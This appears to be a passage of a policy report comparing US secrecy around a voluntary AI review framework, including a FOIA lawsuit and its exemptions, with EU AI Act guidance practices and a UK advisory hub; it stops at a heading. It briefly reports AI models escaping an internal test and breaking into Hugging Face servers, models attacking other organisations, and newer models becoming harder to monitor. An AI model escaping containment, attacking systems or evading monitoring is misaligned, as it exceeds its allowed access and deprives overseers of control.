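Investors make the broader complaint that secrecy hurts the companies they found or back. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, Chavez (2026) says his firm is founding AI companies without being able to read the rules for the models they will depend on. He built earlier companies under demanding privacy laws, and some of them existed only because those laws were public and other firms needed help to comply. He expects secret rules to favour established companies, since start-ups have no lobbyists and no seat at the meetings. A second investor, Griff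 Bohm, backs companies that check AI systems for safety and compliance. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) reports that he thinks secrecy leaves them without a specification to build to.

Chavez reports that the June suspension hampered planning at his firm's companies, and that secrecy severely impedes a product that picks the best frontier model for each task. But he doesn't name any company he decided not to found, and his firm was about to finance two AI start-ups and form another. His declaration is therefore an experienced investor's prediction, but weak evidence that investment has already fallen.

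California legislators had a more immediate use for the text because in August they were considering a bill to set up voluntary AI safety standards and name independent organisations to check models against them. Becker (2026) says in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* that the bill could cover some of the same ground as the federal framework, including cybersecurity, but that no member of the legislature could read the framework to find out. He adds that federal officials have suggested federal law may override state AI laws. The legislators did lack the text, but we can only guess whether reading it would have changed the bill or anyone's vote.

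Journalists cannot check what officials say about the framework against its wording. Hendrix (2026), who edits Tech Policy Press, says in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* that he wanted to investigate whether access had gone to political insiders or donors. He claims only that nobody outside can find out, not that it did. Secrecy also hurts the government, because if officials treated everyone fairly, it can't easily disprove the suspicion.

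### Developers and allies outside the room

None of these witnesses develops frontier models, so their declarations contain little about the developers that were not at the White House briefings. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry, like the public, does not know the thresholds or who the partners are. A small developer with a closed model could ask officials whether its model is covered, but doing so would draw their attention to the model before the developer knew what the review involves. The same problem keeps many taxpayers from asking for rulings.

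It is unclear how many small developers face this choice. If the framework covers only state-of-the-art models and leaves out open ones, as sources told Axios, most small developers fall outside it. They may lose more as customers than as developers if larger rivals get early use of a new model as trusted partners and small developers don't know how to apply.

Allied governments are also guessing how Washington will run the review, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A ministry that wants to defend its networks with an American model can't tell whether it could become a trusted partner or would have to wait for the public release. It also has reason to ask whether it could suddenly lose the model, since the June order cut off all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries.

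### Researchers and the government's test results

Independent researchers need to know which dangers the government already tests for. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. By late August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent groups it had invited to investigate, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that evaluators working on that failure could not know whether the government's review tests for it. They might duplicate the government's work or leave a gap that each side assumes the other has covered.

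CAISI, the government's testing centre, could have filled some of that gap, but in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its model evaluations. The argument about hidden thresholds does little to justify that halt for models already on the market. Anyone can test a released model, so a public score tells an adversary little new. The evaluation would also give a hospital deciding whether to buy the model an assessment that the seller didn't write.

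Jake Taylor, who was responsible for establishing CAISI, argued in August that the government should create public, standardised testing tools. According to Hendrix, he thinks having tests that people trust matters more than the risk of helping adversaries. Developers could train their models on fully public tests, so it may be best to publish the method and some sample problems and keep the rest hidden, much as with school exams.

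### The letters

Senators pressed the administration in a letter of August 3, and Democrats wrote again in October. Twenty-eight organisations also wrote to Trump on September 9, asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led that letter. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour small government, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which are on the left.

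They asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. That concession makes the request harder to refuse, because the White House can't answer it by citing the classified tests.

Parts of the letter go beyond what outsiders know. The signatories wrote that the framework includes the power to deny the public access to a model, but the people who described it to Axios mentioned no such power. The signatories also feared that secrecy would hurt open-source labs. But if the framework excludes open models, those labs may have an advantage over closed competitors, though they can't confirm this without seeing the text.

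### How the lawsuit reached 30 records

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to the Treasury, BIS, the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy in the White House. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for the framework's full text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration launched in July under the same executive order.

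The request sensibly left out the classified benchmarks and thresholds, whose secrecy the government can best defend. But even if the request fully succeeded, it would not tell a developer how capable a model must be to fall under the review.

FOIA normally gives an agency 20 working days to respond to a request and 10 calendar days to decide whether to expedite it. ONCD wrote that it would need longer because of limited resources. The science office asked for the request to be sent another way. Protect Democracy went to court on September 1 and asked a judge to order the agencies to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30. It argued that new models were going through the review every few weeks, so records that arrived after many months would be of little use.

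By September 15, the two sides had told the court that Protect Democracy would accept a shorter list of records: the framework's text, the documents naming the trusted partners, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then refused to produce key documents despite an agreement struck in September. An agreement to search for fewer records doesn't necessarily commit the government to releasing them.

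On October 30, ONCD replied on behalf of all four agencies that they had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. Outsiders learned the framework's title, date and length from the attached index, which described each record.

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed | Main weakness of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | It appears to be a final text, and an official had implied that it was unclassified |
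| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 | Little; it is a draft containing legal discussion |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | The government chose which partners to clear |

The messages about trusted partners in the index start on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the text meant to govern the process. To support its legal authority, the government cited only a draft written nine days before Trump signed the order. The four agencies may have no later legal analysis, or another part of the government may hold one. The NSA, which decides whether a model is covered, isn't a defendant.

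### The four exemptions

An agency that withholds a record must show that a FOIA exemption applies and release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. A judge can read the record in private to check, and seven pages would not take long to read.

**Exemption 1** protects information that the government has properly classified for national security. ONCD applies it to both the framework and the partner messages, claiming that disclosure could cause grave damage. But the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified, and The Next Web reported that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Officials also let three companies edit a draft.

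One innocent explanation is that the final text contains classified passages that the draft lacked. Another is that the official spoke imprecisely. Officials may also have classified the text later. The 2009 executive order on classification allowed an agency to do so even after a FOIA request, if a senior official took part in the decision. But it prohibited classifying information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment. Protect Democracy could ask when the government classified the framework and why every line needed to be classified.

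Exemption 1 is still the government's best argument. Judges usually accept a detailed sworn explanation from security officials, and remarks by unnamed officials to reporters don't normally count as official disclosure. Protect Democracy's most realistic gain under this exemption is a partial release, with passages about testing and storage blacked out.

**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute requires or allows the government to withhold. ONCD relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects signs of cyber threats and defensive measures that companies share with the government. The Act could cover a report of a newly found software flaw, but it less clearly covers a procedure that officials wrote or the name of a hospital with early access to a model.

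Exemption 3 is stronger when the statute behind it is meant to protect the kind of information being withheld. In a 2025 case that the Department of Justice has summarised, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used both exemptions to withhold parts of a letter from two senators. It relied on a law that protects intelligence sources and methods, so the judge could ask much the same question under each exemption. The 2015 act isn't meant to protect sources and methods, and the government's index doesn't cite the intelligence law.

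**Exemption 4** protects confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that information qualifies at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's customer list could easily meet that test. The government claims this exemption only for the partner messages.

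A list of cleared partners is a difficult case because it combines the developer's information with the government's decision. If a developer submitted 200 customers and officials approved 100, the developer may have a claim to the names but not to the approval decision. A court could let the government black out the names and release the rest, such as any conditions on access. It might also order the government to release the names of partners that have already identified themselves publicly.

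**Exemption 5** protects memoranda within and between agencies that the government would not have to hand over in a lawsuit. ONCD invokes three privileges under it, which cover advice given before a decision, conversations between lawyers and clients, and communications with the president and his close advisers.

The draft executive order fits all three quite well. It came before a decision, it reportedly includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers, and it was for the president to sign. The administration took a similar position in another case in November, when it cited presidential privilege to withhold a memo by the former Attorney General on whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege to avoid turning over Qatari Air Force* (2026). A White House official called that standard procedure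 for advice to the president.

The framework fits the deliberative process privilege badly because it is a finished document that the government briefed companies on. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court held that papers exchanged between an agency and outsiders pursuing their own interests were not internal. The developers that edited the draft also had their own interests. The presidential communications privilege is harder to overcome because it can cover final documents, although it does not cover every text written on a president's orders.

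### Is the framework secret law?

In 1975, Martin Ginsburg complained to the Senate about "secret law" in tax rulings. The Supreme Court had just taken up the same idea in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). Sears wanted memoranda in which the national labour board's lawyers decided whether to bring cases against employers and unions. The Court ordered the board to release the memoranda that closed a case, because they explained a final decision. It let the board withhold those that started one, because they were part of preparing for litigation.

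An agency may not use Exemption 5 to hide the rules it actually applies, often called its working law. FOIA separately requires agencies to make their final opinions, policy statements and certain staff instructions available without waiting for a request. Someone affected by a decision should be able to read the standard behind it, even if they can't see the internal debate that produced it.

The government can object that a voluntary framework isn't law. Its text may be closer to an offer, which a company accepts by handing over a model. The text may also let officials decide each case on its merits, which would leave less of a rule to disclose.

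But courts look at how an agency uses a document. In *Coastal States Gas Corp. v. Department of Energy* (1980), the department tried to withhold memos in which its lawyers told auditors how to interpret oil price rules, arguing that they were informal advice that bound nobody. The appeals court ordered their release, partly because staff had kept them and treated them as precedent. FOIA also requires agencies to publish policy statements, which are non-binding by definition. The framework's voluntary status therefore shouldn't be enough to keep it secret.

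The best evidence that the framework is working law would be proof that officials consult it when deciding how to review a model or whom to clear. The 28 partner messages show that officials were making such decisions, but some of the messages were sent before the framework was finished, which suggests that officials could make these decisions without it. Messages from August and September would be more useful if they refer to the framework's terms.

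The closest case is *Center for Effective Government v. State Department* (2013), in which a trial judge ordered the release of President Obama's directive on foreign development aid. The directive was unclassified and had circulated widely inside the government. The judge rejected the claim of presidential privilege and criticised governing by secret law. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but if the framework is unclassified, Protect Democracy has a stronger argument than the Center had, because the framework also reached private companies.

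The working law doctrine would probably defeat the claim that the framework is part of an internal debate. It does not override proper classification or force an agency to reveal a company's trade secrets. The draft order is also likely to stay secret, because legal advice doesn't become working law just because an agency receives it. So the doctrine helps only if the judge first rejects or narrows the claims under Exemptions 1 and 3.

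Courts can also accept delay as a compromise. The Federal Reserve used to publish its instructions for buying and selling government securities about a month after adopting them, when they were no longer in force. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 could justify such a delay if immediate release would seriously harm the government's operations in the market. Applied to the framework, the case supports withholding partners' names until a model's public release, but it gives less support to withholding a general procedure for as long as it applies.

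Bot Mutiny, which reported on the October letter on November 6, found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed. Protect Democracy's September motion was about speed, so it doesn't address the government's claims. The parties would normally argue those claims in a later round, when the government would have to support its index with sworn statements.

Congress could get the text sooner. FOIA doesn't allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, and a committee can issue a subpoena. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take control in January. The president could still claim executive privilege, and a committee that receives a classified text can't simply post it online. Its members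 could then use the framework to write a law, but Legion, the start-ups and the researchers still wouldn't have access to it.

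## How does the EU combine private contact with public guidance?

The European Union publishes the rules that frontier developers must follow. How officials apply them to a particular model is mostly known only to the developer and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The rules also leave the hardest question, how dangerous a model may be, largely to the developer, which must set its own limit in writing and show that limit to the AI Office.

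### From the Act to an email

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, binds every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Act doesn't set a level of hacking ability above which releasing a model is unlawful.

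In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models and companies these duties cover. The guidelines are not law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Public consultation changed them. The Commission's preliminary view was that a model that can generate text or images would typically count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^22 operations, according to Mondaq's *Commission Seek AI Guideline Guidance* (2025). The final guidelines raised that figure tenfold, which excluded many smaller models. They also encouraged developers to cooperate informally with the AI Office while training a model with systemic risk.

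The code of practice came out the same month. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most advanced models. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

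The European Commission says in its published questions and answers that, for developers that have signed the code, it concentrates on checking whether they follow it. Other developers must report what they do instead, for example by comparing their measures with the code's. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

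Finally, a developer can write to the AI Office or ask for a meeting. The Act gives the reply no special legal force. EU courts can hold an authority to precise and unconditional assurances, but an official's informal view will rarely be either.

### The hacking case under the code

Suppose the developer whose model can break into a monitored network has signed the code. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will meet the Act's condition for systemic risk. Developers plan their computing needs in advance, so the notice may come months before release.

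The developer also needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how it handles systemic risk in all its models. The framework sets out tiers of risk, defined mostly by what a model can do, and the safeguards each tier requires. One tier might cover models that can take over a small unprotected network, and the next might cover models that can take over a large monitored one. The developer chooses these tiers itself but has to justify them.

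The developer then applies the framework to the new model. The code singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a signatory must write scenarios showing how each risk it identifies could cause harm. Here, one scenario might be that a criminal group gets around the filters and attacks a hospital. The developer tests the model, usually with outside evaluators, then estimates the risk and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back.

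It records the results in a Model Report. The table shows who gets to read what.

| Document | What it contains in this case | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | The tiers for hacking ability and the safeguards for each | The full text, within five business days of the developer's final approval | A summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
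| Model Report | Tests, scenarios, safeguards and the reasons for release | The full text by the time of release, with a possible extension | A summary of the results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Supporting records, kept for at least ten years | Details behind the tests and decisions | Whatever it requests | Nothing |

In a fast release, the extension could let customers use a model for three weeks before officials see the complete test results. For example, a developer that puts a model on the market on Monday, March 1, 2027, can send a short interim report that day and the full one up to 15 business days later, on March 22. The code gives the AI Office no power to approve a release in advance, so a developer that wants the Office's opinion beforehand has to ask for it informally.

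The developer may remove commercial secrets from its public summaries, along with details that would weaken its safeguards if published. It may black out parts of the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it. That exception could become important for American developers, who may be barred from sending the AI Office results from the classified US tests.

The framework must also state whether governments influence the developer's release decisions and, if so, by what process. This covers influence such as the US government's request that OpenAI limit its launch of GPT-5.6. A signatory must therefore give the AI Office some account of how it handles such requests, even if it never publishes it.

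Under the code, two signatories with equally capable models could set different limits and reach different decisions. The AI Office can compare their frameworks and question the looser one, but outsiders can compare only what the companies publish, and some choose to explain more than others. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI published its own account of how its safety work matches the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

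### Inside the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce where signatories can discuss how to apply the code. Signatories can choose whether to join, and most have, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). The AI Office must call at least one meeting a year and can call more, including at members' request.

Members may discuss new research, changes in the technology and how to carry out the code's commitments. They can comment on guidance documents, hear what the AI Office expects and collect views from outsiders. Their comments don't replace the AI Office's formal public consultations. The AI Office has published the rules of procedure, which it calls a Vademecum, and a list of members. It has also promised to register the meetings and publish high-level summaries, leaving out commercially confidential material.

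The Taskforce held its fourth meeting on July 17, 2026, about two weeks before enforcement began. One topic was the "marginal-risk" clause in some developers' safety frameworks, which covers what they may do if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. In the hacking case, the developer might argue that its own release would add little danger because a rival has already released a model with the same ability.

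The AI Office told the members that such clauses should apply only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. An outside developer can learn from this that it shouldn't treat every rival's launch as an excuse to invoke such a clause. The account doesn't define "exceptional", which a member could have asked about. The AI Office did voluntarily give an account of the meeting, whereas the White House left outsiders to learn about its August briefings from anonymous sources.

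### What happens to information a developer hands over

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations and national security. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Someone could still request a developer's file under the EU's 2001 regulation on public access to documents, but there are exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, which apply unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

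This reduces a developer's exposure but doesn't stop the Commission from using what it learns in enforcement. Under Article 91, the Commission can request any documents and information it needs to check whether a developer complies. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may, but need not, open a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation with the developer.

If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can demand better safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also impose this fine on a developer that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer.

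Under Article 93, if the developer of a systemic-risk model offers during a private structured dialogue to reduce a particular risk, the Commission can also make that commitment binding and close the matter. The developer in the hacking case might promise to serve only vetted security teams until its filters improve. A binding decision would give it much firmer assurance than an encouraging email from an official, but would not bind its rivals.

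The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act just before enforcement began. It entered into force on July 27, 2026 and mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's original proposal did not change Articles 78 and 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, written after the amendments, still describes Article 91 as a power to require documents from model developers. The AI Office gained powers to inspect premises and interview people, but only for the AI systems it supervises, meaning products built on models.

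### Sandboxes cover products, not models

Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes, contains the Act's clearest protection for companies that follow advice. A company agrees a plan with a national authority and tests its AI system under supervision for a limited time before selling it. The authority explains what it expects and helps the company find and reduce risks. If the company keeps to the plan and follows this guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms.

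When a company finishes its time in a sandbox, the national authority writes an exit report on what the company did, what resulted and what both sides learned. The company can use the report as evidence of compliance, and the authorities that check products must give it favourable weight. The Commission and the AI Board can read it if the company agrees. The report can be published only if both the company and the national authority agree, so either can prevent competitors from learning from it. National authorities must also report on their sandboxes every year and publish at least an abstract, which can share general lessons without a company's consent.

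A frontier developer would want this protection, but it can't use a national sandbox to settle what its duties are for a model. Sandboxes are for AI systems, while the Commission enforces the duties for general-purpose models. A company that builds hospital software on a frontier model could enter a sandbox, but the model's developer would still answer to the AI Office.

The Act originally required each member state to open at least one sandbox by August 2, 2026, and the 2026 amendments extended the deadline. The Commission had also proposed letting the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises. A developer could then test its own chatbot there, which might produce useful guidance about the model inside it, but the immunity would cover only the chatbot, not the model.

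### Practice since August 2026

Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without yet discussing access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once enforcement started in August.

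At the end of July, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told them about their models' attacks on other organisations before the incidents became public, according to a report carried by Euronext. The AI Act's duty to report incidents already applied, although the Commission could not yet fine developers for ignoring it. Their early disclosure is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that developers would disclose as much without that duty. Both companies also had reason to expect that the incidents would become public anyway.

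The first formal requests for information followed in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them August 24, while Mondaq dates them August 29. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on August 26. Mätzler is also a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office.

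Mätzler adds that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". In some other areas of EU law, a company can decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers misleadingly. Mondaq describes the same distinction for AI systems under the amended Act. For models, however, Article 91 requires the developer to supply what the Commission asks for, and the Act provides for fines if it doesn't. The requests were therefore probably binding despite their title.

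The Commission asked one group of companies about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, the second group contained more than 30 companies that had neither published the required training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. In other reports, "more than 30" is the total number of companies questioned. If Mondaq is right, the AI Office sent its formal copyright questions only to companies that had not talked with it informally, which gives developers a good reason to respond when it approaches them informally.

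Officials wouldn't say at first who had received the requests. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic. The same month, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that officials were drawing on a scientific panel of 60 experts and guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and for how long, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Every frontier developer has to decide how long to test, and a smaller one would benefit from reading the advice.

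In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. By disclosing these topics, the Commission told other developers what to check in their own models. It has not published the companies' answers or said which ones it found acceptable.

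The nearest thing to public guidance from this period is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on October 28. It interprets the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and concentrates on the part that most needed clarification. A signatory must assign four tasks:

- overseeing how the company manages risk;
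- owning particular risks;
- supporting and monitoring the people who own them;
- checking independently that the whole arrangement works.

The report analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. In the hacking case, it would help the developer decide who should approve the release, but not whether to approve it. It is not presented as the answer to a particular company's question. There is still no known case of the AI Office answering one developer privately after August 2 and then publishing the substance of its answer.

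### A question that a regulator asked in public

Under EU data protection law, a company's problem can lead to a public opinion within a set time. Article 64(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets any national data protection authority ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, for an opinion on a matter of general importance. A company can't request an opinion from the Board directly. The Board has eight weeks to answer, and can take six more if the question is complex.

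Ireland's Data Protection Commission used this procedure in September 2024. It supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. That summer it had pressed Meta and X over their use of Europeans' posts to train AI, and Meta had paused its plans. The Irish authority asked the Board four questions:

1. When does a model trained on personal data count as anonymous?
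2. Can a company rely on its "legitimate interest", instead of people's consent, to develop a model?
3. Can it do so to use a finished model?
4. If a company trained a model unlawfully, what follows for later use of the model?

The Board met with companies and other interested groups in November and consulted the AI Office. It adopted Opinion 28/2024 on December 17, about 15 weeks after the request. The maximum is 14 weeks, but that period starts only when the Board has a complete file.

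The Board rejected the claim that AI models never contain personal data. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's personal data from it, or of getting such data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. A company has to show this with evidence, and the Board listed the kinds of tests and design choices that could help it do so.

The Board accepted that legitimate interest can justify both developing and using a model. To rely on it, a company must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against people's rights. The balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect and on safeguards such as an easy way to object.

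Under the opinion, the GDPR does not apply to the later operation of a truly anonymous model, even if its training was unlawful. If personal data remain in the model, authorities must judge each case, and a company that buys the model should make a reasonable check of how the developer trained it. Authorities can order remedies as severe as deleting the model.

The Board did not say how low the probability of extraction must be to count as insignificant, or decide whether any particular model was lawful. Its opinion did not cover especially sensitive data, such as health records, or the rules on using data for a new purpose. A developer could therefore read the opinion closely and still not know whether its own model met the Board's criteria.

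When Meta announced in April 2025 that it would start training on Europeans' public posts, it nevertheless said the opinion had affirmed its original approach. The Board had not assessed Meta's approach. But because the opinion was public, national authorities, privacy groups and rival developers could compare Meta's claim with the text, which they could not have done if the Irish regulator had advised Meta in a private letter.

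The procedure also protected the companies behind the question better than removing their names would have, because the regulator asked it in its own name. Many people could guess that Meta and X had prompted the question, but nobody had to publish the companies' files. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure that requires a public answer to a developer's question by a fixed date. Fifteen weeks would be too slow for a release due next month, but the answer would help the next developer with the same problem.

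### Do signatories get privileged access?

Signatories meet the AI Office, hear its expectations and can comment on its guidance, while everyone else gets a summary. In April 2025, before the Taskforce existed, two groups that track lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected to unequal access during the drafting of the code. They said model developers had attended special workshops with the drafters while other participants had fewer chances to influence the text.

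The main defence of the AI Office's closer contact with signatories is that any developer of a general-purpose model can sign the code and can withdraw at any time. The final text of the code is also the same for signatories and critics. A developer that refuses the commitments has a weak claim to help shape how others carry them out, and the AI Office can reasonably spend more time with companies that have agreed to show it their frameworks.

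This defence works for Meta, but not for a university that tests models or a hospital that depends on one, because neither develops a general-purpose model and so neither can sign. They have weaker channels. The Act created an Advisory Forum in which companies and civil society advise the Commission, and the AI Office briefed it on enforcement in November 2026, Uuk reports. Companies that build on a model can file a formal complaint against its developer. They cannot learn through either channel how the AI Office answers a signatory's question, so fuller Taskforce summaries would help them more than an extra consultation.

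Private contact might also make officials too sympathetic to the companies they see most. The AI Office will find that hard to avoid while it relies on those companies for information. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In September the Commission was still building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). Three civil society groups, backed by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders in an open letter to fund the capacity to verify what developers declare. Funding that capacity would reduce officials' dependence on private contact more than a rule about who may attend meetings would.

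### Does public guidance come too late?

The code was due in May 2025 but came out three weeks before developers' duties began, as Andrews reported for the IAPP. The guidelines came out about two weeks before the duties began. Developers had to decide within days whether the Act covered them and whether to sign a long document. The one-year wait before enforcement made the short notice much less harmful, and the Commission promised not to treat signatories as breaking the code merely because they needed time to implement it fully.

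Guidance has continued to arrive late, though. The report on internal responsibilities appeared more than 15 months after the code and almost three months after fines became possible. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images took effect on December 2, 2026, while the guidelines explaining it were still a draft, open for comments until January 8, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For high-risk systems, lawmakers postponed the duties themselves, partly because technical standards were late.

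The code's vagueness is harder to judge. Phrases such as "exceptional circumstances" and "insignificant" likelihood leave companies guessing, but a precise hacking score written into the code in July 2025 would probably have been out of date by the time Mythos appeared. The drafters instead let developers set their own tiers, which also gives the AI Office a growing collection of real limits to compare. The Commission has to review the code at least every two years and could use that review to publish the range of limits it has seen for hacking ability, without naming the companies. Until it does, developers with regular access to officials can ask what a vague phrase means for their models, while others have to guess or hire a lawyer who has seen the AI Office's answers to other clients.

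## What happens when advice is given privately and a summary is published?

Other firms can learn from private advice if the regulator later publishes it without the confidential details of the firm that asked. Schemes in Britain and Japan have done this for ordinary legal questions, though the published text often came late or left the hardest part of the question unanswered. None is known to have answered a question about the safety of a frontier model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and publishes results, but it has no power to approve or block a release.

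### The UK's AI and Digital Hub

In April 2024 four British regulators, working through a joint body called the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), opened a one-year pilot that gave companies free, informal advice. The four were the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. According to DRCF's *AI and Digital Hub*, an applicant needed a new or adapted product that was digital or used AI and would benefit consumers, businesses or the UK economy. The applicant's question also had to fall within the remits of at least two of the regulators. Firms of any size could apply, as could law firms and consultants.

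Officials first worked with the applicant to refine its question. One regulator led the drafting of the answer, and every regulator involved had to approve it. The applicant then had five working days to mark anything in the answer that it considered confidential and explain why. After consulting the applicant, the regulators published a case study, leaving out the applicant's name if it asked. Publication was a condition of taking part, so every applicant knew that at least part of the answer would be made public.

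Under DRCF's conditions, an applicant needed permission to show the advice to anyone except its lawyers and auditors. A start-up therefore couldn't give the advice to an investor without permission, although anyone could read the published anonymous version. The regulators probably wanted to stop firms from using the advice as a seal of approval, since the conditions also forbade them from implying endorsement.

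The advice was not binding. The regulators could change their minds and could still take enforcement action against a firm that had asked for advice. Of the risks discussed in the second section, the Hub reduced exposure but not enforcement, so a firm that suspected it was already breaking the law had good reason to stay away.

The Hub received 30 applications, according to DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). Nine applicants got full answers and 11 got partial help. The other 10 either did not meet the criteria or could not go further, for example because they stopped responding. Most applications came from small or very small companies, and most were about AI.

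The regulators aimed to answer within eight weeks but took between 93 and 169 days (about 13 to 24 weeks). They had to refine vague questions and get approval from several organisations, and some of the policy they were explaining was still being developed. They published the first case studies on February 10, 2025, ten months after the launch.

The pilot cost about £1.27 million including preparation, or about £63,000 for each firm it helped and £159,000 for each of the eight published cases. A permanent service should cost less per case, because these figures include the cost of setting up and advertising the Hub.

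### What the case studies contain

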